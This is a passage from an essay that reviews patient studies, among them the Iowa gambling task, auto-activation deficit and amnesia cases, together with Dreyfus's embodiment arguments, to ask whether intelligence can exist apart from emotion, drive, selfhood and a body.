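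Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that these patients still received signals by other routes, such as hormones or the muscles of the face, or that they relied on the as-if loop. Each answer is possible, but Dunn and colleagues object that together they make the hypothesis very difficult to disprove, because no experiment could block every route at once. They conclude that the hypothesis needs more evidence to remain tenable, though they find reasonable support for Damasio's claim about which brain areas are involved in decision-making. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, a 2015 overview, defends the hypothesis. It mentions evidence from brain imaging and drug studies, and argues that critics wrongly assume that markers must be unconscious or must replace reasoning.

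A 2025 review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, rejects the somatic marker hypothesis as a weakened version of the nineteenth-century James–Lange theory, which held that emotional feelings come from bodily changes. It describes somatic markers as arising only after the brain has evaluated what is rewarding or punishing, so feedback from the body seems unnecessary. This objection weakens the claim that human reasoning needs a body more than the claim that it needs emotion, because the evaluation could itself be part of an emotion.

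### The order of the cards

The myopia explanation also has a problem because, as Maia and McClelland point out, the game never delays a loss. A player who draws from deck B either loses $1,250 at once or doesn't lose it at all, so even someone who cared only about the next card should learn to avoid that deck.

They suggest that the patients' real difficulty is giving up a choice that used to pay. The first nine cards in Deck B all win, putting the player $900 ahead, but the tenth leaves the player $250 behind. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation by changing the order of the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked best at the start. Maia and McClelland report that the patients' overall performance on the shuffled game was indistinguishable from that of healthy players.

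In an earlier experiment by Rolls and colleagues, patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes won points by touching one pattern on a screen and leaving another alone. When the experimenters swapped the patterns' roles, the patients could say that the rule had changed but did not change their behaviour. Both Rolls's group and Fellows and Farah found that patients who were worse at such reversals also had more trouble in everyday life, which suggests that the deficit is not limited to card games.

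Difficulty with reversals is not the whole explanation either. *Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Learning from Observed Outcomes* reports that ventromedial patients, as a group, did not differ significantly from healthy people on a reversal task when the rewards were fully predictable. Two of the patients completed only one reversal each, while the others averaged 4.7. People with damage to the same area may therefore have quite different problems.

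Mitchell could argue that the signal to abandon a losing deck is itself a functional emotion because it shifts priorities. By that standard, every program that learns from reward would have emotions, which is the same problem that EPAM's interrupt raised. The shuffled decks provide no evidence that playing well requires anything more, such as dread of the next loss.

The largest recent analysis of the game also weakens its value as a test of emotion. *The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task* (Moore, Naragon-Gainey and colleagues, 2025) combined 39 samples containing 994 people with brain injuries and 1,194 controls. The injured people scored 0.57 standard deviations lower on average, a moderate difference. But small studies tended to report larger differences, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.20, which could not be distinguished from zero.

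The analysis covers injuries of every kind, including some mild, self-reported ones, and Moore and colleagues had too little information to compare injuries by location. The difference could therefore be much larger for ventromedial patients. Some studies have found that damage elsewhere has a similar effect. In one, nine people with strokes in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, also did worse than controls. So a poor score can have causes other than a loss of emotion.

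### When less emotion helps

*How Neurobiology Elucidates the Role of Emotions in Financial Decision-Making* cites the Iowa findings as evidence that emotions are necessary for sound financial decisions. Baba Shiv and his colleagues found a counterexample in 2005, using an investment game that rewarded people for ignoring their fear of losing. In each round, players could keep their money or invest it. According to *Taking gambles at face value*, investing was worth $1.25 on average and keeping the money was worth $1, so the best strategy was to invest every time. Patients with ventromedial damage invested more often than healthy players and made more money, presumably because an occasional loss bothered them less.

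A person who can either keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that pays $2.50 or nothing will get $1.25 on average by betting. Over 20 rounds, someone who always bet would have only about a 13% chance of ending up with less than someone who always kept the dollar. Yet after three losses in a row, many people would rather keep the next dollar. Their caution would be sensible if the losses were evidence that the coin was unfair, but when they know the odds, it costs them money on average.

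The Iowa task rewards learning to avoid risky decks, while the investment game rewards continuing to take a risk. A patient who responds weakly to losses will do badly in the first and well in the second, even if they reason equally well in both. Weaker emotion is therefore compatible with good decisions, at least when the environment suits it.

### A patient with almost no fear

A woman known as S.M. has lost most of her capacity for fear. A rare genetic condition, Urbach–Wiethe disease, destroyed both of her amygdalae, small structures deep in the temporal lobes that help the brain respond to threats. The neuroscientist Justin Feinstein and his colleagues took her to a shop that sold snakes and spiders, walked her through a haunted house and showed her frightening films. She reported other emotions but almost no fear, and at the shop she was curious enough to want to touch the animals.

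S.M.'s general intelligence is roughly normal, so an adult can evidently reason without much fear of outside threats. She has also repeatedly ended up in dangerous situations, which suggests that knowing about danger does not fully replace fear in keeping her safe. But she can still feel some fear. In a later experiment, she panicked after inhaling carbon dioxide, which makes people feel as though they are suffocating. Her case shows that intelligence can be separated from most fear, but it provides little evidence about intelligence without any emotion.

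### Damage in infancy

EVR and most other ventromedial patients had decades of normal emotional life before their injuries, so their cases provide little evidence about whether reasoning needs emotion to develop. Testing that requires patients who were injured much earlier in life.

Anderson, Bechara and colleagues (1999), in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, studied two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic cognitive abilities but severely disturbed social behaviour, and like EVR they were insensitive to the future consequences of their choices. Unlike people injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about social and moral questions. They seemed never to have properly learned how people should behave, which EVR knew but failed to act on.

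The trouble could take years to appear. Anderson and colleagues describe a boy who recovered well from early surgery, reached the usual milestones and had only mild difficulties in his first years at school. By the age of nine he generally lacked motivation and had little social life.

*Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* describes a man injured at nine, later than the patients injured as infants but earlier than those injured as adults. He had been well mannered and an excellent student before an iron bar struck his head in a sawmill. He became quarrelsome and, as an adult, attacked friends over trivial matters. He avoided asking for forgiveness because he feared that he would attack them again if they reproached him. He seems to have understood that he should apologise, and even predicted his own behaviour, but could not rely on himself to control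 it.

These cases fit the idea that children need normal emotional responses to learn social and moral rules, though they can learn much other reasoning without them. But the evidence is thin, because Anderson and colleagues studied only two patients with early damage, and neither grew up without emotion. The damage may also have disrupted learning directly. *Early bilateral and massive compromise of the frontal lobes* describes an eight-year-old, GC, with damage to nearly all of the frontal lobes. GC had trouble with abstract thinking and self-control, while social and emotional functions were considerably preserved. This is almost the opposite of what Anderson and colleagues found, so early frontal damage evidently does not have one predictable result.

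### Shared circuits

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa questions the assumption shared by all these studies that some parts of the brain are for emotion and others for thinking. In *The Cognitive-Emotional Brain* (2013), he argues that the amygdala, usually considered an emotional structure, also affects attention and perception. Areas of the prefrontal cortex associated with planning and memory also respond to emotional information. Many of these regions are hubs connected to large parts of the brain. Pessoa concludes that complex behaviour comes from networks whose members change with the task, and that no region in them is purely emotional or cognitive.

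Moore and colleagues likewise warn against assigning a behaviour to one brain region. They describe a common distinction between "cold" mental control, such as holding a number in mind, and "hot" control, such as making a risky choice, but note that everyday tasks use both. Someone in a tense conversation with her boss has to remember what she meant to say and notice that he is getting annoyed. If her working memory fails, she may lose track of her plan and say something impulsive.

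Pessoa's evidence supports Mitchell's description of human intelligence as strongly integrated. Emotion and intelligence could still be separable, because two functions that share an organ can be separated. People use the larynx both to breathe and to speak, yet patients who lose it can still breathe through an opening in the neck. Since emotion and intelligence share circuits, an injury large enough to abolish all emotion would probably destroy much else. That would explain why nobody has found a patient with high intelligence and no emotion, whether or not such a mind is possible.

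The argument is also a problem for Damasio. If the ventromedial cortex is not an emotion area, damage to it doesn't remove only emotion and leave the rest of the mind intact. EVR may have lost the ability to compare unlike options, or to act on what he knew, along with some of his feelings. Dunn and colleagues describe a patient, RMB, who did badly on the gambling task after frontal damage but reacted normally to emotional pictures. Something other than a general loss of emotion must have caused RMB's poor choices.

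### Whether practical judgement is part of intelligence

Patients with ventromedial damage typically have trouble with personal and social choices, such as whom to trust and when to stop deliberating. They often keep the abilities that intelligence tests measure, but not all patients with frontal damage do. *Cognitive reserve and cognitive performance of patients with focal frontal lesions* found that people with damage in various parts of the frontal lobes scored lower than healthy people on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The researchers had to exclude 78 patients, 60 of whom had little or no test data because they could not cope with the tests. Published studies may therefore understate the effects of frontal damage.

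EVR's scores refute the strong claim that any serious loss of emotion ruins reasoning. They are also evidence against Mitchell's statement that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports a rationality separable from emotion, though they are far from showing that a "pure" rationality exists. Whether EVR kept his *general* intelligence depends on whether the term includes managing one's own affairs.

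There is a good case for leaving the ability to act on what one knows out of the definition of intelligence. Half the patients in the 1997 experiment knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. A doctor who smokes also acts against what she knows, and nobody thinks she is less intelligent for it. EVR would presumably have done well on the test-based definition by Hendrycks and colleagues.

Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at finding means to one's ends. By that definition, a man who wants a successful business and picks a disreputable partner has shown too little intelligence. So the definition behind the orthogonality thesis supports Mitchell more than one based on tests does. The definition of general intelligence as learning, reasoning and solving problems across many domains also seems to cover choosing a business partner, since that is a problem and personal life is a large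 domain. On that reading, EVR's intelligence became less general, even though he could still solve most problems a psychologist gave him.

Something other than emotion might be able to play the same role in decisions. Simon's "impatience" rule would stop a machine from spending two hours choosing a restaurant. It would help much less with choosing a business partner, because nobody can list every sign of dishonesty in advance. People with normal emotions also choose the wrong partners.

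## Losing drive or selfhood while keeping intelligence

Unlike EVR, who stayed active but chose badly, people with auto-activation deficit start almost nothing. The syndrome follows damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. These groups of cells deep in the brain help to select and begin actions. Left alone, the patients hardly move or speak, and many report that they do not think either, but some can solve difficult problems that someone else gives them. Their cases therefore test whether intelligence needs desire, and cases of severe amnesia similarly test whether it needs a narrative self.

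### Patients who act only when prompted

The French neurologist Dominique Laplane described the first case in 1981, a 25-year-old businessman with brain damage from a wasp sting. The man lay awake on his bed for hours, asking no questions and showing no interest in anybody. *Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt, Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues, 2008) reports that he could still play bridge at a high level when someone prompted him.

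Laplane, Baulac and colleagues (1984), in *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia*, reported three patients who did little after recovering from toxic damage to the brain. Neither dementia nor paralysis explained their inactivity, since their intellectual capacities were normal and they had little or no trouble moving. They became active when stimulated. Two also had repetitive habits that looked like compulsions.

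A later series of eight patients showed the same loss of drive with preserved intellect. Scans of seven of them showed that the prefrontal cortex was less active than the rest of the brain, although the visible injuries seemed to be in the basal ganglia. The prefrontal cortex may have still been able to work but stopped receiving the signals that normally activate it.

Laplane and Dubois (2001), in *Auto-Activation Deficit*, add that patients typically feel that their mind is empty when nobody is stimulating them. The neurologist Michel Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, describes one such patient, a university professor who had sometimes started work at three in the morning before a series of small strokes. In seven years of appointments after the strokes, he never began a conversation with his neurologist. He sat silent and motionless until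 the first question came, then answered it briefly and appropriately. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about in the meantime, he always said he had been thinking of nothing.

Nobody can check such a report directly, and the professor might have had thoughts that he failed to notice or immediately forgot. Sleep research shows at least that some patients' brains can still produce experiences without a prompt. Leu-Semenescu, Uguccioni and colleagues (2013), in *Can we still dream when the mind is blank?*, woke patients from REM sleep, when vivid dreams are most common. Even patients whose minds were blank during the day reported dreams, according to Medical Xpress' *Dreaming is still possible even when the mind is blank* (2013).

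Patients can lose the drive to meet even basic bodily needs. A retired police officer whom Habib examined never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without eating, and ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his favourites. Yet patients still feel hunger and pain, according to Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M*, which describes a man who dived into his swimming pool, took a couple of strokes, stopped and sank. He realised he was drowning and knew a few kicks would save him, but he did not kick until he saw his daughter diving in to rescue him.

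A patient can keep the ability to reason while hardly ever using it, just as Mr. M kept the ability to swim, and most definitions treat general intelligence as an ability. But Scientific American also reports that patients pass intelligence tests only if the examiner keeps urging them on. A normal score therefore shows what patients can do when someone else makes up for the drive they lost to injury.

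### Squeezing for money

Patients with auto-activation deficit might do so little because they cannot turn an intention into movement, because nothing seems worth having, or because seeing that something is worth having no longer makes them act. To separate these explanations, Schmidt and colleagues compared 13 of these patients with 13 people who had Parkinson's disease and were not taking medication for it. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine in the basal ganglia and often causes apathy as well.

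Everyone squeezed a hand grip in two tasks. In the first, the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze. In the second, they offered different sums of money, and a harder squeeze won a larger share of the sum. Someone with ordinary motivation would presumably squeeze harder for a large sum than for a small one. The experimenters also measured skin conductance as a sign of how strongly each sum affected the person emotionally.

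The patients with auto-activation deficit were as good as the Parkinson's patients at adjusting their grip when instructed, so they understood the task and could control their muscles. Their skin responses to the different sums were also similar. But unlike the Parkinson's patients, they did not squeeze harder for more money. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the damage had cut the link between evaluating a reward and making an effort to get it. The links from seeing money to valuing it, and from hearing an instruction to obeying it, still worked.

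If this is right, these patients kept only one of the two parts of desire. The money still seems to have mattered to them, in a weak sense, but they were not disposed to do anything about it. Habib had proposed a similar explanation, in which part of the basal ganglia turns emotional evaluations into action.

The evidence that the patients' emotional response was intact is weaker than the evidence of their impairment. Skin conductance rises with any kind of arousal, so it can't establish that a patient wanted the money. The Iowa experiments had the same problem. The comparison group also had Parkinson's disease, which can itself dull the response to reward. In *Reward sensitivity deficits modulated by dopamine are associated with apathy*, the pupils of apathetic Parkinson's patients responded less to rewards. Matching the Parkinson's group therefore doesn't show that a patient's emotional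 response was normal.

The apathetic Parkinson's patients in that later study nevertheless moved their eyes faster for larger rewards. This is roughly the reverse of what Schmidt and colleagues found, and it suggests that apathy can come either from valuing rewards less or from failing to act on their value. But the reversal may be partly due to how the responses were measured. Larger rewards increased pupil size by up to 59% but eye-movement speed by only about 3.9%, so a weakened response would be hard to detect in the eye movements.

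### Trouble with planning

Reports of "normal intellect" can leave out a patient's worst results. Habib's professor had a high level of intellectual functioning and a fully intact memory, but he did very badly on the Wisconsin card sorting test. In this test, a person must work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number. The examiner says only whether each choice is right, and later changes the rule without warning. After 50 attempts, the professor had not found even the first rule. The police officer also had trouble with the test, though less.

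General intelligence includes solving unfamiliar problems, and here the person has to think of possible rules without help. If the professor failed because no ideas came to him unprompted, his loss of drive had damaged his intelligence, as Mitchell would expect. Or the strokes may have harmed his planning separately, by damaging circuits near those for motivation.

A patient known as LD supports the second explanation. He was a 26-year-old kitchen worker whose heart stopped after a heroin overdose. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed him for three years. When he came out of a coma, he neither spoke nor began any activity unless someone stimulated him, and he reported complete mental emptiness. By the end of the three years he was choosing films, going shopping and having dreams again. Between the assessments at 15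 and 36 months, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%. Most of his test results changed much less:

| Test | Typical healthy score | LD at 15 months | LD at 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning puzzles (Raven's matrices) | 100 | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal intelligence scale | 100 | 79 | 84 |
| Card sorting: categories completed | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Words produced that begin with a given letter | 16 | 3 | 9 |
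| Words remembered without cues | 39 | 15 | 13 |
| Words remembered with or without cues | 46 | 40 | 40 |

LD's lack of drive probably doesn't explain all his difficulties, because his poor recall didn't improve when his drive returned. His memory scores at 15 months do seem consistent with a lack of drive, since he remembered few words unaided but most of them when the examiner gave him cues, just as he did little unless someone prompted him. He did get better at producing words, so drive may explain part of that difficulty. He still needed other people's help with complicated plans.

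Habib describes a 58-year-old travelling salesman who had small strokes on both sides of the thalamus, which is connected to the basal ganglia. At first he had problems with memory and abstract reasoning as well as a profound loss of drive. The cognitive problems gradually disappeared within a year, but he still sat in an armchair all day unless somebody urged him to move.

Riveros and colleagues also cite two patients with damage to the globus pallidus, one of the basal ganglia. The first, whose damage was in the lower part, lost drive without developing planning problems. The second, whose damage was in the upper part, developed planning problems without losing drive. Riveros and colleagues infer that motivation and planning depend on different circuits. Chater's warning applies to that inference, but the first case alone is evidence that planning can survive a loss of drive.

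Such clear cases are rare. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a stroke patient who lost drive, planned poorly and confabulated, sincerely reporting false memories. *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* (2006) offers an explanation for why loss of drive and poor planning occur together. In most cases of auto-activation deficit, the lesions affect both the part of the globus pallidus that serves emotion and the part that serves planning. An injury to both would impair drive and planning even if neither depended on the other.

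Most people with damage to the basal ganglia do not lose their drive this severely. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia* found reports of abulia, a marked lack of will and initiative, in 28% of people with damage to the caudate nucleus and 10% of those with damage to the lentiform nucleus, which includes the globus pallidus. Neurologists chose the famous cases from this minority partly because the contrast between intellect and inertia was surprising. These cases show that intelligence can survive a loss of drive, but not how often it does.

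### A drug that restored the response to reward

KD, a 41-year-old man, lost his drive after strokes in the globus pallidus on both sides of the brain. His IQ remained in the normal range, but he lost his job and then lacked the drive to claim unemployment benefit. He had been a music enthusiast, but after moving house he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered". Doctors partly reversed the loss of drive with a drug.

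Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013), in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, gave him a game in which he watched a light turn from red to amber to green and then had to look quickly at a target. The reward in pence fell with every millisecond, t, after the green light:

R = 150 × e^(−t/100)

A player who moved their eyes at the exact moment the light turned green earned 150 pence. A delay of 100 milliseconds reduced this to about 55 pence, and a delay of 200 milliseconds to about 20. People need about 200 milliseconds to start an eye movement, so anyone who waited for the green light could earn very little. To win more, a player had to guess when the light would turn green and risk a fine of 10 pence for moving too soon.

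Healthy players gambled in this way on 42% of trials and guessed correctly about half the time. KD moved early on only 8% of trials, usually too early, and showed no sign of learning to gamble. He averaged 14 pence a trial, compared with 18 for the healthy players. An hour after one dose of levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, he began to learn. He moved early on 14% of the first 100 trials and 43% of the last 100, and his correct guesses outnumbered mistakes by about four to one. Practice probably doesn't explain the change, because six healthy players who repeated the game without the drug hardly changed. Ropinirole, a drug that acts directly on dopamine receptors, later worked even better, and KD became less apathetic and more sociable.

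KD's recovery suggests that his link between valuing and acting was weak rather than permanently broken, and that dopamine could strengthen it. But he is only one patient, and some of his globus pallidus had survived the strokes. Levodopa had made no difference to LD.

KD's results also support Mitchell's case in one respect. The experimenters had told every player to make as much money as possible, so KD had been given a goal, but he still failed to adopt the strategy that would achieve it. If intelligence is skill at finding means to an end, as Bostrom defines it, KD showed less of it in this game when rewards did not motivate him. A defender of separability could answer that KD knew gambling would pay but couldn't be bothered, as with the music system.

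### Whether the desire has gone

These patients show that intelligence can exist without desire only if they have no desires, and they may still have some. An injury can stop people from acting on a desire without removing it. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* notes that people with a related problem, adynamia, often know what they want to do and talk about their plans, but lack the drive to begin. Desire without action is at least imaginable. The philosopher Galen Strawson describes imaginary beings, the Weather Watchers, who care about the weather but cannot act.

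Auto-activation deficit usually seems more severe than that. The police officer made no plans. A 70-year-old retired teacher quoted in Scientific American called her nephew's death "quite tragic" and added that it was now "not such a big deal". She could still judge that his death was sad, but she felt little sadness. Yet Schmidt and colleagues report that patients may react to good or bad news with appropriate emotion and then quickly return to a neutral state. If so, some patients have feelings and desires that need a stimulus to bring them out.

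This possibility is a serious problem for the inference, because intelligence tests also provide a stimulus. When somebody sat the businessman down to play bridge, he must have aimed to win tricks, or he would have had no reason to play one card rather than another. The game may have revived a desire to win, or he may simply have adopted the aim of the person who prompted him. Either way, he was disposed to bring something about while he was playing well, so his case doesn't show that anyone can think skilfully without any aim.

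His case does show that a thinker's aim can come from someone else. Auto-activation deficit leaves patients with almost no operational autonomy and little goal autonomy, yet many can reason well about a problem that someone else has chosen. This is good evidence that human intelligence can survive without autonomy, but not that it can develop without it.

None of these patients grew up with the syndrome. The professor had been energetic and curious for decades before he lost his drive, and the businessman had learned bridge while he still had the desire to play. A child with the same deficit from birth would not reach for toys or ask questions, and might learn very little unless adults prompted her all day.

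### Losing the story of one's life

Amnesia can take away much of a person's narrative self but leave them able to reason. K.C. crashed his motorcycle in 1981, at about the age of 30, and suffered brain damage, including to nearly all of his hippocampus, a structure in each temporal lobe that is essential for remembering events. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, he could no longer re-experience any part of his past or imagine personal events, but his general intellectual ability, language, working memory and ability to plan were intact. He still knew many facts about himself and the world that he had learned before the accident.

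After surgery to control his epilepsy, H.M. lost less of his past but could form few new memories of events. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* reports that after the operation he failed to recognise the hospital staff and had forgotten that his favourite uncle had died three years earlier. His personality and general knowledge were unimpaired, and he could still learn motor skills. He also learned the layout of his house from living there every day.

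K.C. and H.M. both had normal general intellectual capacity, according to *Content-specific vulnerability of recent episodic memories in Alzheimer's disease*. But if general intelligence includes the ability to learn, they had lost an important part of it. K.C. could learn new facts only slowly, and H.M. forgot the events of each day. Both would score lower for this under the test-based definition by Hendrycks and colleagues.

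Even so, these learning problems came from damage to the memory system, not from the loss of a life story, which the same damage caused. K.C. and H.M. could still follow an argument or solve a puzzle, so abilities such as these evidently do not require remembering a continuous personal history.

Other traits on Mitchell's list largely survived. *Like a rolling stone* reports that people with profound amnesia still experience emotions and can learn which experiences are good or bad, which helps them maintain relationships. K.C. did change from a thrill-seeking extrovert into a reserved man who rarely began a conversation. But his injuries reached the thalamus and the amygdala, so amnesia may not have been the cause.

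### Growing up without remembering

K.C. and H.M. both reached adulthood with normal memory, so their cases don't show whether intelligence needs a narrative self to develop. People with developmental amnesia provide better evidence, because their memory for events was impaired from birth or childhood. In 1997, the neuropsychologist Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues described young people with the condition who had damaged hippocampi but had learned to speak, read and understand the world.

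Jon is one of the best-studied cases. A lack of oxygen around birth left both his hippocampi at about half their normal size. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* reports that he attended a normal school until he was 18 and had a verbal IQ of 108, slightly above the average of 100. He did well on tests of vocabulary and comprehension but very badly when he had to recall events. His poor memory made working difficult, though he had a job as a gardener's assistant.

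KA, another man with severe neonatal oxygen loss, had an IQ of 97 but scored 53 on a memory scale, according to *Refining understanding of working memory buffers through the construct of binding*. He often repeated himself without realising it and could not find his way around unfamiliar places.

H.C., a woman who never developed normal memory for events, finished an ordinary secondary school and completed a year of technical college. She had a normal number of close relationships and was engaged at 23, according to *Imagining Other People's Experiences in a Person with Impaired Episodic Memory*. That paper reports a reduction of about 50% in her hippocampi. *Patterns of preserved and impaired spatial memory* gives a later measurement of 30% and reports that her knowledge of facts about herself was intact.

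These cases make it unlikely that a child needs a rich memory of her own past to acquire average intelligence. Ordinary childhood also suggests this, since most adults remember nothing from before about age three, by which time they had learned to walk and talk. But Jon remembered some events in his life, H.C. knew facts about hers, and parents can tell a child the story of her life. So the cases show that a person can develop normally in many respects with a very limited narrative self, but not that she could do so without one.

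### The self that remains

People with amnesia keep a minimal self, and patients with auto-activation deficit seem to as well. LD acknowledged that he was ill, and the professor described his own loss of energy in the first person.

*Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) reports that Patient R remained self-aware despite extensive damage on both sides of the brain to areas that researchers had linked to self-awareness: the insula (which helps to monitor the state of the body), the anterior cingulate cortex and the medial prefrontal cortex. His case is evidence about which brain areas self-awareness needs, but it is not an example of intelligence without a self. It also shows that it is risky to infer from a brain scan alone that a patient has lost self-awareness.

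Testing a patient who lacked a minimal self would be very difficult. To take an intelligence test in the usual way, he would have to understand that the examiner was speaking to him and keep track of which answers he had already given. Most psychologists would count those abilities as signs that he had a minimal self.

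## Common sense, concepts and the body

EVR, K.C. and the patients with auto-activation deficit all acquired their common sense by living in human bodies, so their cases can't show whether a mind without a body could have any. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent decades arguing that it could not. He thought common sense is mainly the ability to see what is relevant, and that people can do this because they have bodies, needs and concerns. Some psychologists and linguists add that human concepts consist partly of bodily experience. Language models learn without a human body, so their successes and failures are evidence about both claims.

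### The frame problem

Suppose a household robot stores 1,000 facts about a kitchen and can perform 50 kinds of action. When it moves a hot pan from the stove to the table, the pan's location changes, but the colour of the walls doesn't. A programmer who tried to state separately what each action leaves unchanged might have to write nearly 50,000 statements. This was the original frame problem. Logicians have since found ways for a program to assume that a fact still holds unless some rule implies a change. But the pan might also scorch the table or melt a plastic spoon, or a toddler might grab the handle. The robot has to notice which of these possibilities matter without checking every fact it knows, which is the difficulty de Sousa had in mind.

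In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) treats the frame problem as one version of this wider problem of relevance. Marvin Minsky had hoped to give computers common sense by storing a few million facts. Dreyfus thought storing the facts would be easy, but knowing which of them mattered in a given situation would be hard. Minsky suggested sorting the facts into "frames", each describing a typical situation, such as a birthday party, and listing what is normally relevant there. But a program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party. Dreyfus argued that it would need another frame to do that, another to choose that frame, and so on without end.

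Even a good frame omits facts that may turn out to matter. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey, its past results and the other horses. But occasionally the deciding fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. An experienced bettor sees at once why such a fact matters, even though bettors don't usually consider it. Dreyfus wrote that this ability can seem magical, since anything could turn out to be relevant to anything else.

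AI researchers of the 1960s and early 1970s avoided the problem by working with "micro-worlds", artificial situations in which only a few features could matter. Dreyfus made a similar complaint about Rodney Brooks's later robots. They constantly consulted their sensors instead of maintaining an internal model of the world, but they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings, so their designer had already settled what was relevant.

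### Why relevance might need a body

People in a classroom read the chalk marks on the board and ignore the chalk dust in the corners. If the room gets too warm, they notice the windows, and they don't have to work out that writing "open windows" on the board won't open them. Dreyfus, drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, argued that experience changes how a room looks to someone, so that the things in it already invite some actions and not others. He denied that people pick the relevant facts out of a neutral list.

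He found a possible mechanism in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on rabbits. A hungry or frightened rabbit sniffs around until it comes across food or a hiding place. In Freeman's model, the better the discovery meets the rabbit's need, the more its neural connections strengthen. Freeman reported that activity across the rabbit's olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first receives signals about smells, reflected what a smell meant to the animal more than the smell itself. When the rabbit learned a new smell, the activity patterns for all the others changed too. If this is right, a rabbit's past hunger has already shaped how it perceives a carrot, so it doesn't have to look up afterward whether carrots are useful.

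Dreyfus concluded that a machine with human common sense would need a model of a body very much like ours, including its needs, desires, pleasures and pains. He accepted that a digital computer could run Freeman's model of the brain, but thought detailed models of human bodies and brains had no chance of being built. His argument therefore links common sense to most of the other traits on Mitchell's list.

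The philosopher John Haugeland made a similar point in 1979, when he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". One of his examples is about a person who left a raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet. Readers need to know only about coats and bathtubs to take "it" to mean the raincoat, since people hang wet coats where they can drip. But Haugeland thought that to understand stories about guilt or self-respect, a reader must care about such things, and that only a being that cares who it is over its whole life can care about them. If he was right, understanding these stories requires a self as well as desires. K.C. kept his language after losing every memory of events in his past, so this kind of caring cannot depend on remembering one's life in any detail.

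Dreyfus was largely right that programmers would not get far by writing common sense down as rules. His inference that common sense therefore requires a body is harder to defend. What is relevant always depends on some purpose, but the purpose need not be the thinker's own. The businessman who played bridge only when prompted could still tell which cards mattered. A footnote in Dreyfus's paper also suggests how a system might do without a body. Freeman's model does not explain how the rabbit learns to approach and eat the carrot, so Dreyfus supplements it with reinforcement learning. Computers can run reinforcement learning too, with a reward chosen by engineers taking the place of hunger.

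*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, by Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, contrasts two visions of what computers could be, one based on symbols and the other on learning networks modelled on the brain. The brothers were more hopeful about networks, but doubted that a network would generalise from its experience as people do unless it shared human needs and emotions and had a humanlike body that could get hurt. Any set of examples fits many possible patterns, and they thought shared needs lead people to see the same ones. This version of the argument applies directly to language models, which nobody programs with rules about relevance.

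### Concepts built from experience

People often describe abstract things in bodily terms, saying that prices rise, a friend is warm or a theory has shaky foundations. Beginning with *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that such phrases reveal how people think and what their concepts consist of. In their account, a child sees the water in a glass get higher as someone pours in more, and later understands other quantities in terms of height.

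In 1999 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed that when a girl plays with a dog, her brain stores some of the activity involved in seeing, hearing and stroking it, and partly re-creates that activity when she later thinks about dogs. He calls this simulation. He and his colleagues tested the idea by asking people to confirm simple facts. People agreed faster that a blender is loud when they had just agreed that leaves rustle than when they had just agreed that cranberries are tart. Switching from taste to hearing seemed to take time, as it does when people perceive real tastes and sounds.

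If human concepts consist of such simulations, a machine without senses or muscles cannot have human concepts, though it might have others that serve the same purposes. Someone who learned about dogs entirely from books would lack the girl's memories of stroking one, but might be better than she is at predicting which breeds will bite.

### The action-sentence experiment

In 2002, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak published what became the most famous evidence for this view. They showed people sentences and asked whether each one made sense. To answer "yes", some people had to move a hand towards their body to reach a button, and others had to move it away. People answered faster when the movement matched the sentence, such as a movement towards the body for "Open the drawer" or away from it for "Close the drawer". They found the same pattern for sentences about telling somebody a story,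 in which nobody hands over an object. Glenberg and Kaschak concluded that people understand such sentences partly by preparing to act.

A much larger test failed to reproduce the effect. Richard Morey and his colleagues, who included Glenberg and Kaschak, coordinated 18 laboratories and registered their methods and analysis before collecting data. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate, published in 2022, was essentially zero. The laboratories tested only one version of the task, so a different version might still show an effect. But textbooks and reviews had relied on the original result for two decades, and it gives no support to the idea that understanding a sentence requires the motor system.

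Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza had already argued in 2008 that such effects would prove little even if they were real. A dog trained to associate a bell with food salivates when it hears the bell, but nobody thinks the dog recognises the sound by salivating. In the same way, someone might understand "Close the drawer" first, and the resulting activity might then spread to brain areas that control the arm. Mahon and Caramazza also pointed to patients with apraxia, who can no longer carry out skilled movements. Some cannot show how to use a hammer but can still name it and explain what it is for.

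They suggested that the body still plays a role, because simulation enriches a concept that is itself more abstract, as when someone who has often used a hammer remembers the jolt in her wrist. Barsalou could answer that the patients have lost the movements but kept other sensory parts of the concept, such as what a hammer looks like.

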